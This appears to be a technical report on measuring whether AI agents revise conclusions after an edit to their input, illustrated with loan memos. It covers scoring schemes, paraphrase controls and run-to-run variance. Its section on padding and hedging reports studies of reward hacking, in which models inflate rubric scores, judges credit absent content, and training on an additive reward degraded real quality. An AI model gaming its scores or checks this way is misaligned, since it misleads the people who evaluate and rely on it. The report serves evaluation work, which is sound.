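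Measuring the matcher's error rate on known changes also helps. Liao and colleagues did this for a related tool by inserting 441 sentences of known types into research paragraphs. The tool flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences. A tester can reverse some conclusions in a copy of the first memo, reword others and count how many of each the matcher labels correctly. This will probably overestimate the matcher's accuracy, because planted changes tend to be easier to find than real ones, as the tests on Swiss government web pages showed.

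## Scoring repeated details against revised conclusions

Once the claims are paired, the tester can sort them by what the agent did with each one. Published labels cover part of this. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) follows claims through a chain of five agents and labels each one equivalent, expanded, contracted, contradicted, or drifted or lost. When the same model worked at all five stages, the share of equivalent claims fell from 75% at the first stage to 63% at the last. Nobody edits the facts within that chain, so a contradiction is an error. After an edit to a loan file, a contradiction may be what the tester hopes to find, so the labels must also show which claims should have changed.

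### One class for each claim

The rule below is put together here for explanation. For each claim, the tester takes the first row that fits.

| What happened to the claim | Class | Example after the cut to $12m |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first memo contains it | dropped | the second memo has no recommendation |
| Only the second memo contains it | added | the bank should ask for a guarantee |
| A restating claim takes over the new detail | echo | earnings of $20m become $12m |
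| A dependent claim should change but stays the same, apart from swapped details | carried over | the ratio is still 3.0 |
| A dependent claim changes as the edit requires | revised as required | the ratio becomes 5.0 |
| A dependent claim changes in any other way | revised wrongly | the ratio becomes 6.0 |
| Any other claim changes its meaning | unrelated drift | sales through supermarkets become sales through restaurants |

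Claims that fit no row correctly stayed the same, unless the claim is the old earnings figure of $20m. If the second memo repeats that figure, the agent probably never read the new one. The tester should note this separately, because the tester can't tell from the memo whether the agent would have recalculated after reading the new figure.

The tester counts a swapped name as echo only in the claim that names the borrower and ignores it in every other claim. Errors in matching claims also affect how they are classified.

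*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) separates the decisions whose correct answer changes from those whose existing answer is now wrong. The two sets differ if the model had already made an error. Suppose the first memo on Halden Foods mistakenly gave the ratio as 5.0. After the cut in earnings, 5.0 is correct, so an agent that recalculates will keep it. The tester should therefore expect changes only to the dependent claims in the first memo that would be wrong for the edited file.

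### Echo share and revision rate

Two fractions summarise the result:

echo share = (claims classed as echo) / (all changed claims)

revision rate = (dependent claims revised as required) / (dependent claims that should change)

The changed claims include those dropped, added or revised wrongly, and any unrelated drift. Both formulas were devised for this report, though similar measures have been published for each. The closest to echo share is the Semantic Edit Ratio in *Re3* (2024), a study of how documents change between versions. The ratio counts only edits that alter a fact, a piece of evidence or a claim, so it would count an echo, such as replacing $20m with $12m, as a meaningful edit.

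The three memos on Marlow Foods score as follows.

| Memo | Changed claims | Echo share | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | borrower, earnings | 2/2 (100%) | 0/3 (0%) |
| Partial | borrower, earnings, ratio | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Revised | borrower, earnings, ratio, limit, decision | 2/5 (40%) | 3/3 (100%) |

Even the fully revised memo has an echo share of 40%, because a correct memo has to name the new borrower and give the new earnings. The figure depends on the edit as much as on the agent. If the tester had lowered only the earnings, an equally good memo would score 1/4, or 25%. If the tester had changed the name, the earnings, and the firm's address, chair and founding date, a memo that reported all five would score 5/8, or 63%. Echo share therefore has no ideal value and is of little use without the revision rate.

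The share of revisions that change content also depends on the unit of counting. In *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of revised student essays, annotators labelled revisions as changes to the surface or to the content. Counting whole sentences, they found an average of 11 content changes and 8 surface changes per draft, so 58% of the changes were to content. In the same essays, that share fell to 45% when they counted smaller units within sentences, with 14 content changes and 17 surface changes per draft.

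### Why one distance is not enough

A simpler approach would be to report a single number for the distance between two lists of claims. The blog post *claim edit distance* proposes something like this for detecting errors in AI-written text. It splits a reference text and a generated text into claims and compares the claims by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. "Claim Overlap" is the share of generated claims that score at least 0.85 against some reference claim. "Claim Similarity" is the average of each generated claim's best score.

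The post tries both on a passage about Leonardo DiCaprio's first major film role, in 1993 at the age of 17.

| Generated text | Claim Overlap | Claim Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts | 100% | 0.97 |
| Same facts, in synonyms | 83% | 0.90 |
| Same facts, with a different emphasis | 67% | 0.89 |
| Wrong year and wrong age | 83% | 0.90 |
| A different actor | 0% | 0.64 |

The contradictory text scores as well as one accurate paraphrase and better than another. The post acknowledges this weakness but still describes the two scores as useful for finding missing claims. Embeddings showed the same weakness with Frias's reversed instructions.

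Better matching would not fully solve the problem. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) measures the change between two sets of beliefs as the share of distinct items that appear in only one set, the same fraction used for the instability of an extractor. With perfect matching, and after the substitution map is applied, the lending memos score 0 for the echoing memo, 2/8 (0.25) for the partial memo and 6/10 (0.60) for the revised one. This order is right, but an agent would also score 0.60 if it changed the same three conclusions to three wrong ones, or if it kept its conclusions and rewrote three claims about where the firm sells its food. The distance measures only how much changed, while the revision rate also needs the tester's list of what ought to change, which takes more work to produce.

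### Giving the decision more weight

The bank acts on the decision, so a tester may want it to count for more than an intermediate figure. If wᵢ is the weight of a claim, and rᵢ is 1 when the agent revised it as required and 0 otherwise, then

weighted revision rate = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Weighting the ratio at 1, the verdict on the limit at 1 and the decision at 3 lowers the partial memo's score from 33% to 20%.

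The tester should fix the weights before seeing any results. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) puts a similar restriction on a system for training medical models. Each criterion for a good answer belongs to one of four classes, from "nice-to-have" up to "contraindication". The system may shift weight towards criteria that the model often fails, but a minor criterion can never outweigh a more serious one. Fan and Yoon also pair each prompt with a version that differs in one fact, and record whether each criterion's target, weight or applicability changes. An edit to a loan file can also change the importance of a claim. The firm's cash reserves are a detail when debt is 3.0 times earnings, but may decide the outcome at 4.1 times.

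Weighting the decision heavily can reward an unsupported conclusion. Suppose an agent writes "decline" but still reports the ratio as 3.0 and the debt as within the limit. Its weighted score is 3/5, or 60%, although nothing in its memo supports the decision and it may have guessed.

### Chains of claims

The echoing memo scores 0/3, but the agent arguably made only one mistake, which was failing to recalculate the ratio. If the ratio really were 3.0, both the verdict and the approval would be correct.

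Teachers have the same problem when a student makes an early slip and then works correctly from the wrong number. Many give credit for the later steps, but this takes judgment. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an electromagnetism answer 4 marks out of 5, treating an incorrect substitution as a minor numerical error. The human marker gave it 1 because the substitution invalidated the calculations that followed. Automatic graders can also be too harsh. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a solution could lose several checkpoints for a single error and then receive a further deduction for a major error, reducing a partly correct proof to 0 out of 7.

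The unsupported "decline" is the reverse case, in which a later claim is right and an earlier one is wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for a claim when the claims it rests on have failed. Their rule for the credit q of claim i is

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ), over all claims j that i rests on

Here pᵢ is the claim's score on its own, and λ is the share of credit it keeps when an earlier claim fails. They set λ to 0.2 for a strong dependence and 0.6 for a weak one. With λ at 0.2 and equal weights, the memo that declines the loan after getting only the ratio wrong would get credits of 0, 0.2 and 0.36 for its three conclusions, and its total would fall from 67% to 19%. With λ at 0, the total would be zero.

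Lv and colleagues tested the rule as a training signal. A model trained with it averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain sum and 64.0 for the version that cancels all credit after a failed claim. That version may score lowest because an automatic judge sometimes fails an early claim by mistake, which wipes out the credit for every later claim. A tester with one memo and three dependent claims can check the early claim by hand.

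Another, simpler way to describe a chain is to check each conclusion against the earlier claims in the same memo instead of against the right answer. In the echoing memo, the ratio doesn't follow from the new earnings, but the verdict and the decision follow from the ratio. In the partial memo, the ratio is right, but the verdict doesn't follow from it, and the decision follows from the verdict. Each memo has one broken link. The partial memo has a higher revision rate because its break comes later, so the rate measures how far along the chain the correction reached, not how many mistakes the agent made. Adding one line that reports where the first break occurs lets a developer see what to fix.

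### Padding, and fixing only what shows

Any of these scores can go up for the wrong reason, particularly if developers train or select agents by them.

The share of correct claims is the easiest score to inflate, because an agent can copy more facts from the file and still approve the loan. *Core* (2024) filters this kind of padding out of factual scoring, where a text can otherwise do well by stating obvious facts or repeating the ones most likely to be true.

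Padding distorts the echo share, but it doesn't affect the revision rate because the tester wrote the list of dependent claims beforehand. Eight newly copied facts would count as added claims and lower the echoing memo's share from 2/2 to 2/10, or 20%, below the revised memo's 40%. Excluding added claims prevents this, but it also excludes any new reasoning.

The revision rate also has a weakness when a report contains many intermediate figures. An agent that updates nine ratios but keeps the wrong decision scores 90%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how strongly a score that adds up points can favour extra details over conclusions. Before any training, it measured how edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming one more concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by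 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

As expected, training on that reward raised the model's score on the criteria used in training, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. A different rule, which gave points for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them and avoided a stated failure, brought the score on the physicians' criteria back up to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1.

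On the lending memo, such a group would contain the ratio, the verdict and the decision, and the partial memo would score zero. *Interlock* (Hao, He et al., 2026) uses a rule of this type to choose examples for training agents. It keeps a run only if the run meets every required criterion, so a correct flight booking does not count if the agent forgets to update the schedule and the budget. With this rule, the partial memo and the echoing memo would again get the same score, so for a tester it seems better to report the revision rate beside a plain yes or no for the decision.

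### Hedged and missing conclusions

An agent can also avoid being wrong by leaving out its conclusions. If the second memo on Marlow Foods gives the new name and the new earnings but drops the ratio, the verdict and the decision, its echo share is 2/5, the same as the fully revised memo's. Its revision rate is 0/3, but only if the tester keeps dropped claims in the denominator. A tester who scored only the claims present in both memos would give 1/1 to an agent that corrected the ratio but left out the verdict and the decision.

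Dropping an outdated conclusion is still less harmful than keeping it, which is one reason to have separate classes for the two. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left in place an old conclusion drawn from it. Later answers were right 90.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% after the researchers removed the old conclusion.

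Hedging is harder to score, because a language model may give credit for a conclusion that the response doesn't state. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and deleted the content that a criterion required, leaving the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 34.6% of about 53,000 cases of undeserved credit, the judge had treated absent or unstated content as present. A sentence such as "the higher debt will need careful consideration" could earn credit for a reversal in the same way, though it fits either decision.

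Fan and Yoon's remedy is to score a response separately on whether it meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and use the lowest of the three scores. For a loan memo, the tester can require the judge to quote the words that state the decision, and give a score of zero if the judge can't.

However, a firm answer is sometimes wrong. If the edit deletes the earnings figure, for example, any definite ratio counts as revised wrongly. The tester's list should allow for such cases, because some scoring guides give confident answers more points. In one case in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the question could not be answered from the evidence, but a response asserting a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than the honest one.

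### An agent that always changes its mind

The revision rate counts only claims that should change, so an agent that reverses its decision after every edit gets full marks for the decision. Null edits expose this problem, but averaging the results from equal numbers of decision-reversing and null edits hides it again.

| Agent | Decision-reversing edits | Null edits | Average | Both right in a pair |
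|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverses | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Never reverses | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right 80% of the time on each | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

In the last column, the agent gets credit only if it responds correctly to both edits of the same file, which neither fixed strategy can do. The calculation assumes that the agent's errors on the two edits are independent.

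Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, used an average of this kind. The models they tested read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. They then read either that she will study late if the library stays open, which makes the conclusion uncertain, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, which leaves it intact. The main score averages a model's accuracy on the two types of case. Of about 30 models, the best reached roughly 50%, no more than a model with a fixed strategy would get. Wilie and colleagues also reported the two accuracies separately, and models that updated well tended to do badly when no update was necessary. *BeliefShift* (2026) likewise uses several scores to distinguish a model that follows the evidence, one that drifts without any and one that resists all change.

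Gardner and colleagues required both answers to be right when scoring contrast sets. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) applied the same rule to pairs of dialogues that contain the same two values and differ only in a final cue about which value is current. A model that chose the same value in both dialogues of every pair would be right in half of the dialogues but in none of the pairs. Across eight models, the share of pairs with both answers right ranged from 2.7% for Qwen-7B-IT to 72.1% for Llama-70B-IT.

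A pair score needs the separate accuracies beside it, because they limit what it can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show that with n pairs and a correct answers in total, the number of fully correct pairs must satisfy

max(0, a − n) ≤ fully correct pairs ≤ a/2

If a model gives 150 correct answers across 100 pairs, the number of pairs with both answers correct must be between 50 and 75. In one example, a model with 150 correct answers gets 55 pairs fully right, and another with 130 gets 45. The first model is better on both counts, but it has slightly fewer complete pairs than expected if its correct answers were distributed at random, while the second has more.

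For accurate models, the pair score may add almost nothing to the two separate accuracy rates. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the original texts and 92.0% of the edited ones. It was right on both in 87.7% of pairs, close to the 87.9% obtained by multiplying the two rates. The pair score is mainly useful for denying credit to fixed strategies.

The choice of null edit also affects how strict the test is. If the tester pairs the cut to $12m with a change of name, an agent that declines whenever a figure gets worse will pass every time. Pairing it with the cut to $16m is stricter, because both edits lower the same figure but only one should reverse the decision. The cut to $16m does change the ratio, so it is a null edit only with respect to the decision.

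### Responding to one fact and writing a good report

An agent with a revision rate of 100% and both decisions right has shown that its conclusions respond to earnings as they should, but its memos may still be poor. If the firm faces a lawsuit that could close it and neither memo mentions the lawsuit, neither list includes a claim about it, so the score doesn't change. If the agent invented the claim about supermarkets and repeated it in the second memo, the claim still counts as correctly unchanged.

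An agent may pass the tests with the wrong rule. If it declined every borrower with earnings below $15m, whatever their debts, it would pass the tests with $12m and $16m, and only an edit to the debt would reveal the mistake. Each edit tests how the decision depends on one input, and a real loan decision depends on dozens of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap between scores on specific criteria and overall quality. Even when they trained a model with a strong judge, judges who scored answers against the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no list preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

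## Separating the effect of the edit from ordinary variation

An agent's memo can change after an edit for two reasons that have nothing to do with the edited fact. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may reach a different conclusion when it runs again on the same file. They also react to changes in wording, so even an edit that shouldn't matter can alter the result. Repeated runs show how much of the change comes from chance, and a null edit of about the same length as the real one shows how much comes from wording.

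| Memos compared | What can make them differ |
|---|---|
| Two runs on the original file | chance |
| Original file and null edit | chance, wording |
| Original file and real edit | chance, wording, the edited fact |

Only the extra change in the last row is evidence that the agent responded to the fact.

### How much identical runs differ

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents a task that ends in a yes-or-no judgment, much like a loan decision. Each agent analysed 700 months of simulated investment returns and judged whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. An agent that approves a loan in nine runs out of ten would disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of runs, which is within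 that range.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero doesn't stop results from varying between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. An agent's best and worst scores over ten runs of the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one case, two runs produced the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded.

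Runs that follow similar steps can differ in what they do at each step. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that repeated each task ten times had an average consistency score of 0.87 for the sequence of tools they used, but 0.69 for what they entered into those tools. Two runs may therefore open the same files in the same order and still calculate different ratios.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how easily a tester could mistake this variation for the effect of a change. The system ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. Its developers removed components that run after the ranking and cannot affect it, but the results still changed because each rerun generated a new ranking. On 624 patients, differences of 1 to 2.5 percentage points in how often the right disease ranked first were within the range that rerunning alone produces.

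Some of the variation comes from the scoring. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured variation from the agents and from the scoring separately for two models. Rerunning the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points in their success rates, and rescoring fixed runs with an AI judge gave 0.95 and 0.79. With loan memos, the extractor's instability adds to the variation in the same way.

### When a paraphrase changes as many answers as the edit

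Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how often a harmless edit changes a model's answers. They first swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should not matter, and a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, changing about as many tokens as the swap, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant.

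A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference of 1.4 percentage points was significant (p = 0.038), but a tester without a control would have reported the full 7.4% as the effect of the swap.

The paraphrase has to match the real edit in length because longer paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A paraphrase shorter than the real edit would therefore make the edit look more influential than it is.

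Yang and colleagues next reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. For each question, they tested four edits on two models with five measures of change, for 120 tests in total. Only five tests showed significantly more change than a matched paraphrase, and all five involved adding colourful language to the smaller model's input. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect.

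Judged by repeated runs alone, with ten answers per prompt, the answers differed by more than chance in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 did not pass the paraphrase test. This gap is a good reason to use both controls, although wording may not explain all of it because the two tests use different statistics.

A very strict control could also hide real effects. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. The test can still miss real effects, because the medical samples were small and a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, so the real edit needs a larger effect to stand out. A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference between the effects of the edit and a paraphrase, so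 gender may still have had an effect.

### Why probabilities reveal more than changed answers

Counting changed answers misses any shift that is too small to reverse one. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M, it is

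JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02.

For each case i, they subtracted the shift caused by the paraphrase from the shift caused by the real edit:

Δᵢ = JSD(original, real edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

A paired t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain:

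t = mean of Δ / (standard deviation of Δ / √n)

Here n is the number of cases. Some cases are borderline, and almost any edit shifts the model's answer to them. Pairing helps because subtracting within each case removes much of this variation between cases. A flip rate is one total for the whole dataset rather than a graded shift for each case, so Yang and colleagues tested the difference in flip rates between the real edit and the paraphrase by redrawing the cases at random 1,000 times and recalculating it each time.

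In simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates mostly missed. The advantage also appeared in a test where models classified people as professors or nurses from their real biographies. Across 4,472 biographies, swapping the gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to move an evenly balanced prediction from 50% to 38%. Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "professor". Few answers flipped because most predictions were far from balanced, but the bias was real and had a consistent direction.

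Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and the probability of the next token means little for a forty-page memo. A tester can instead estimate the probability of approval from the share of runs that end in approval. With ten runs, the estimate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, so small shifts are hard to detect.

### Null edits for agents that work in many steps

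*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two kinds of harmless edit to arithmetic, mathematics and research questions given to agents. Some edits reworded the question by paraphrasing it or replacing words with synonyms. Others changed its presentation by reordering it, reformatting it or adding an irrelevant sentence. Across ten models and about 11,150 edited questions, rewording changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes of similar size. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and agent design.

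In a separate model, the agent's first step stayed about equally close to the original after both kinds of edit, but from the second step on, its reasoning moved further from the original after rewording. A tester who looked only at the first step would miss this difference.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Zhang and Guo ran each original question only once, so their data don't show how many answers would have changed on a plain rerun. Chance should affect both kinds of edit, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but other problems might. A small model wrote the paraphrases, some of which may have changed the question. A second AI judge rescored a sample of the decisions and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.50). Rewording had the larger effect in just 20 of 36 combinations, and on the separate model the gap was only about one point, even on the tasks where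 Zhang and Guo expected it.

Reordering the rows of Halden's accounts may be too small a change to serve as a control for an edit that changes words or figures. A closer control for replacing "$20m" with "$12m" would be to change another figure that has no bearing on the loan, such as the year the firm was founded. The tester can also paraphrase a phrase of the same length as the edited text.

The null edit must not hint at the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted success in 61% of samples when Liu added a sentence telling it that earlier research had found a real signal in the data, and in 32% when the added sentence described success as very unlikely.

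### A test that compares groups of outputs

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a general test of whether an edit changes a model's outputs by more than chance. It has five steps:

1. Run the model k times on the original input and k times on the edited input.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of original outputs, and of every original output with every edited output. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of embeddings.
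3. Calculate T, the distance between these two sets of scores. They use the JSD for this too.
4. Pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate T. Repeat this B times.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If the edit has no effect, the "edited" labels are arbitrary, so the real T should look like the shuffled ones. A small p means that few shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

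The test shuffles whole outputs instead of similarity scores, which avoids the error in FiSCo's t-test of treating overlapping pairs as independent.

Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a health question and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". The answers changed significantly for two of four unrelated roles, a comedian and a conference reviewer, but for none of the four medical roles. Once prompts reached 800 tokens, the test detected no significant change for any role. A loan file is far longer, and embeddings often miss a reversed decision, so a test based on whole-memo similarity could easily miss the change that matters to the bank.

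A significant result also means only that the outputs changed, and a paraphrase could cause that too. Rauba and colleagues therefore suggest testing two groups of edits, those that should change the output and those that should not, and comparing how often the test detects a change in each.

### Applying the test to claims

The same shuffling works with revision rates in place of embeddings. This adaptation is an illustration, not a published test. Suppose the tester has listed m dependent claims that the edit should change. After applying the substitution map to the original memos, the tester calculates a revision rate for any two memos a and b:

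R(a, b) = (listed claims that are wrong for the edited file in a but right in b) / m

Dividing by the full list every time gives a score even when memo a already contains the conclusions that the edited file requires. The test statistic is then

T = average R(original, edited) − average R(original, another original)

The second average shows how often a rerun on the unchanged file would look like a revision.

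If we compare only the decision on the Halden loan, m is 1. The agent approves the loan in 9 of 10 runs on the original file and in 6 of 10 runs on the edited file, which lowers earnings to $12m. Pairing each original memo with each edited one gives 100 pairs, of which 36 (9 × 4) go from "approve" to "decline". Pairing the original memos with each other in both orders gives 90 pairs, of which 9 (9 × 1) go from "approve" to "decline". T is therefore 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26.

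Those 190 pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 20 memos. Treating them as independent would give a p-value of about 0.00001. Five of the 20 memos say "decline", and those five could be distributed among the 20 in 15,504 ways. In 2,352 of these, no more than one is in the original group, so the p-value is 2,352 / 15,504, or 0.15. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples, gives the same one-sided result.

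Ten runs of each file therefore cannot establish whether the edit had an effect. The six approvals after the edit are still mistakes, because the loan exceeds the bank's limit. The lower earnings may or may not be why the agent declined the other four.

To control for wording, the tester compares the real edit with a null edit. If the agent approves the loan in 8 of 10 runs after the null edit, the tester shuffles those ten memos with the ten from the real edit, leaving out the original memos, and the p-value rises to 0.31.

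However many times the tester runs it, one null edit shows only how the agent reacts to one particular change. A stronger design uses many loan files, each with a real edit and a matched null edit, and calculates for each file

D = revision rate after the real edit − revision rate after the null edit

The tester can then apply a paired test to the D values, as Yang and colleagues did with Δ, to see how the agent behaves across loans. Running the agent repeatedly on one file shows its behavior on that loan.

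### How many runs are enough, and what they cost

The number of runs depends mainly on how strongly the agent responds. The table gives one-sided p-values from Fisher's test for several possible results.

| Approvals, original file | Approvals, edited file | p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.01 |
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.04 |
| 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.03 |

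Four runs of each file are enough when the agent always changes its decision. If its true approval rate is 90% for one file and 60% for the other, the tester needs about 30 runs of each file for an 80% chance of a significant result. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their coding benchmark typically takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

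The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, since adding runs until p drops below 0.05 produces too many false alarms. Testing many edits also produces too many. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 edits each p-value has to be below about 0.004. A p-value that low is impossible with four runs of each file and only just possible with five.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) examine this in a longer task. Six combinations of coding agent and model each worked 52 times on improving a program that predicts flight delays. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two combinations apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

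With one model, they estimated that a run cost $0.08 through one agent program and $1.86 through another, mostly because the provider could reuse more earlier text at a discount with the first. Running an original file, a real edit and a null edit 30 times each would therefore cost between $7 and $167. Tasks that take hours cost more, and someone also has to check the extracted claims.

One way to save money is to pause a long run just before the agent opens the accounts, save its state, and continue several times from there with each version of the file. The results apply only to runs that reach that point in the same way. If the agent has already read the old earnings, the pause is too late, because the agent's notes will contradict the edited file.

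Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend continuing from saved states to find out why agents fail. One of their controls replaces the agent's history with harmless text of the same length, much like a matched null edit. They also warn that a saved state may be incomplete. In a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% did. The saved state omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. Before testing an edit, a tester should therefore continue from the saved state with the file unedited and check that the results match those of uninterrupted runs.

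## What tests of current agents have found

Four recent studies changed the input to an AI system and checked whether the output changed too. Turk edited cancer patients' records. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) altered the data that agents used to answer biology questions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) scrambled datasets before an agent analysed them. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) planted flaws in papers and gave them to programs that write peer reviews.

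None of the main results comes from matching the claims in two reports. Each study compares something simpler.

| Study | What the system produced | What the main result compares |
|---|---|---|
| Turk | treatment recommendations | decisions |
| Zhang and Li | a multiple-choice answer or a few numbers | final answers |
| Rewolinski and colleagues | a score from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), with an explanation | final answers |
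| Dycke and Gurevych | a full peer review | number of comments on soundness, tone and overall score |

A decision that stays the same when it should change is a carried-over claim, so even a simple comparison can detect it. But the comparison can't show where the agent's reasoning went wrong.

### Treatment advice after a changed fact

Turk used 224 cases from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. A typical record was about 80,000 characters long. Before running any model, Turk wrote 12 kinds of edit, each with an expected change and a scoring rule. For example, HER2-positive cancers have a large amount of a protein that drugs such as trastuzumab target. If an edit makes the cancer HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending those drugs. Its score is

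- 1 if it drops all of them
- 0.5 if it drops some of them, or only hedges in its rationale
- 0 if it recommends them as before

An AI judge receives the recommendations from before and after the edit, along with the expected change and the rule. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of the judge's scores.

The half score is the closest published count of echo. When an edit deletes a past operation, a model gets 0.5 if its rationale mentions the change but its recommendations stay the same. A loan memo that mentioned the lower earnings and still approved the loan would be a similar case. But a model also gets 0.5 if it drops one HER2 drug and keeps another, which is a partial revision of its decision. Half scores made up 13% to 24% of results, depending on the model, and include both kinds of response.

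Turk tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which now have newer versions. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each type of edit. A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumour, such as its HER2 status.

| Edit | Edited cases | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a failed earlier treatment | 269 | 0.58 (GPT-5.4) | 0.87 (Grok 4.20) |
| Reverse a biomarker | 129 | 0.33 (GPT-5.4) | 0.52 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
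| Delete a biomarker | 80 | 0.23 (Grok 4.20) | 0.41 (GPT-5) |
| Change the surgical history | 306 | 0.04 (GPT-5.4) | 0.17 (Grok 4.20) |
| All edits | 789 | 0.31 (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 (Grok 4.20) |

The total includes five cases with a changed disease stage, too few to interpret. Five of the six models scored lower when a biomarker was removed than when it was reversed. Grok 4.20 responded best of the six to a failed treatment and worst to a missing biomarker, a difference its average score doesn't show.

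Turk compared these results with a coverage score, which measures how well a model's advice on the unedited records matches the specialists' advice:

coverage = 0.6S + 0.2T + 0.15(1 − V) + 0.05P

S is the share of strongly agreed treatments that the model recommends, and T is the share of tacitly agreed ones. V is how often it recommends a treatment that the specialists rejected, and P rates how plausible its other suggestions are. GPT-5 came first on coverage and fourth on sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 came last on coverage and first on sensitivity.

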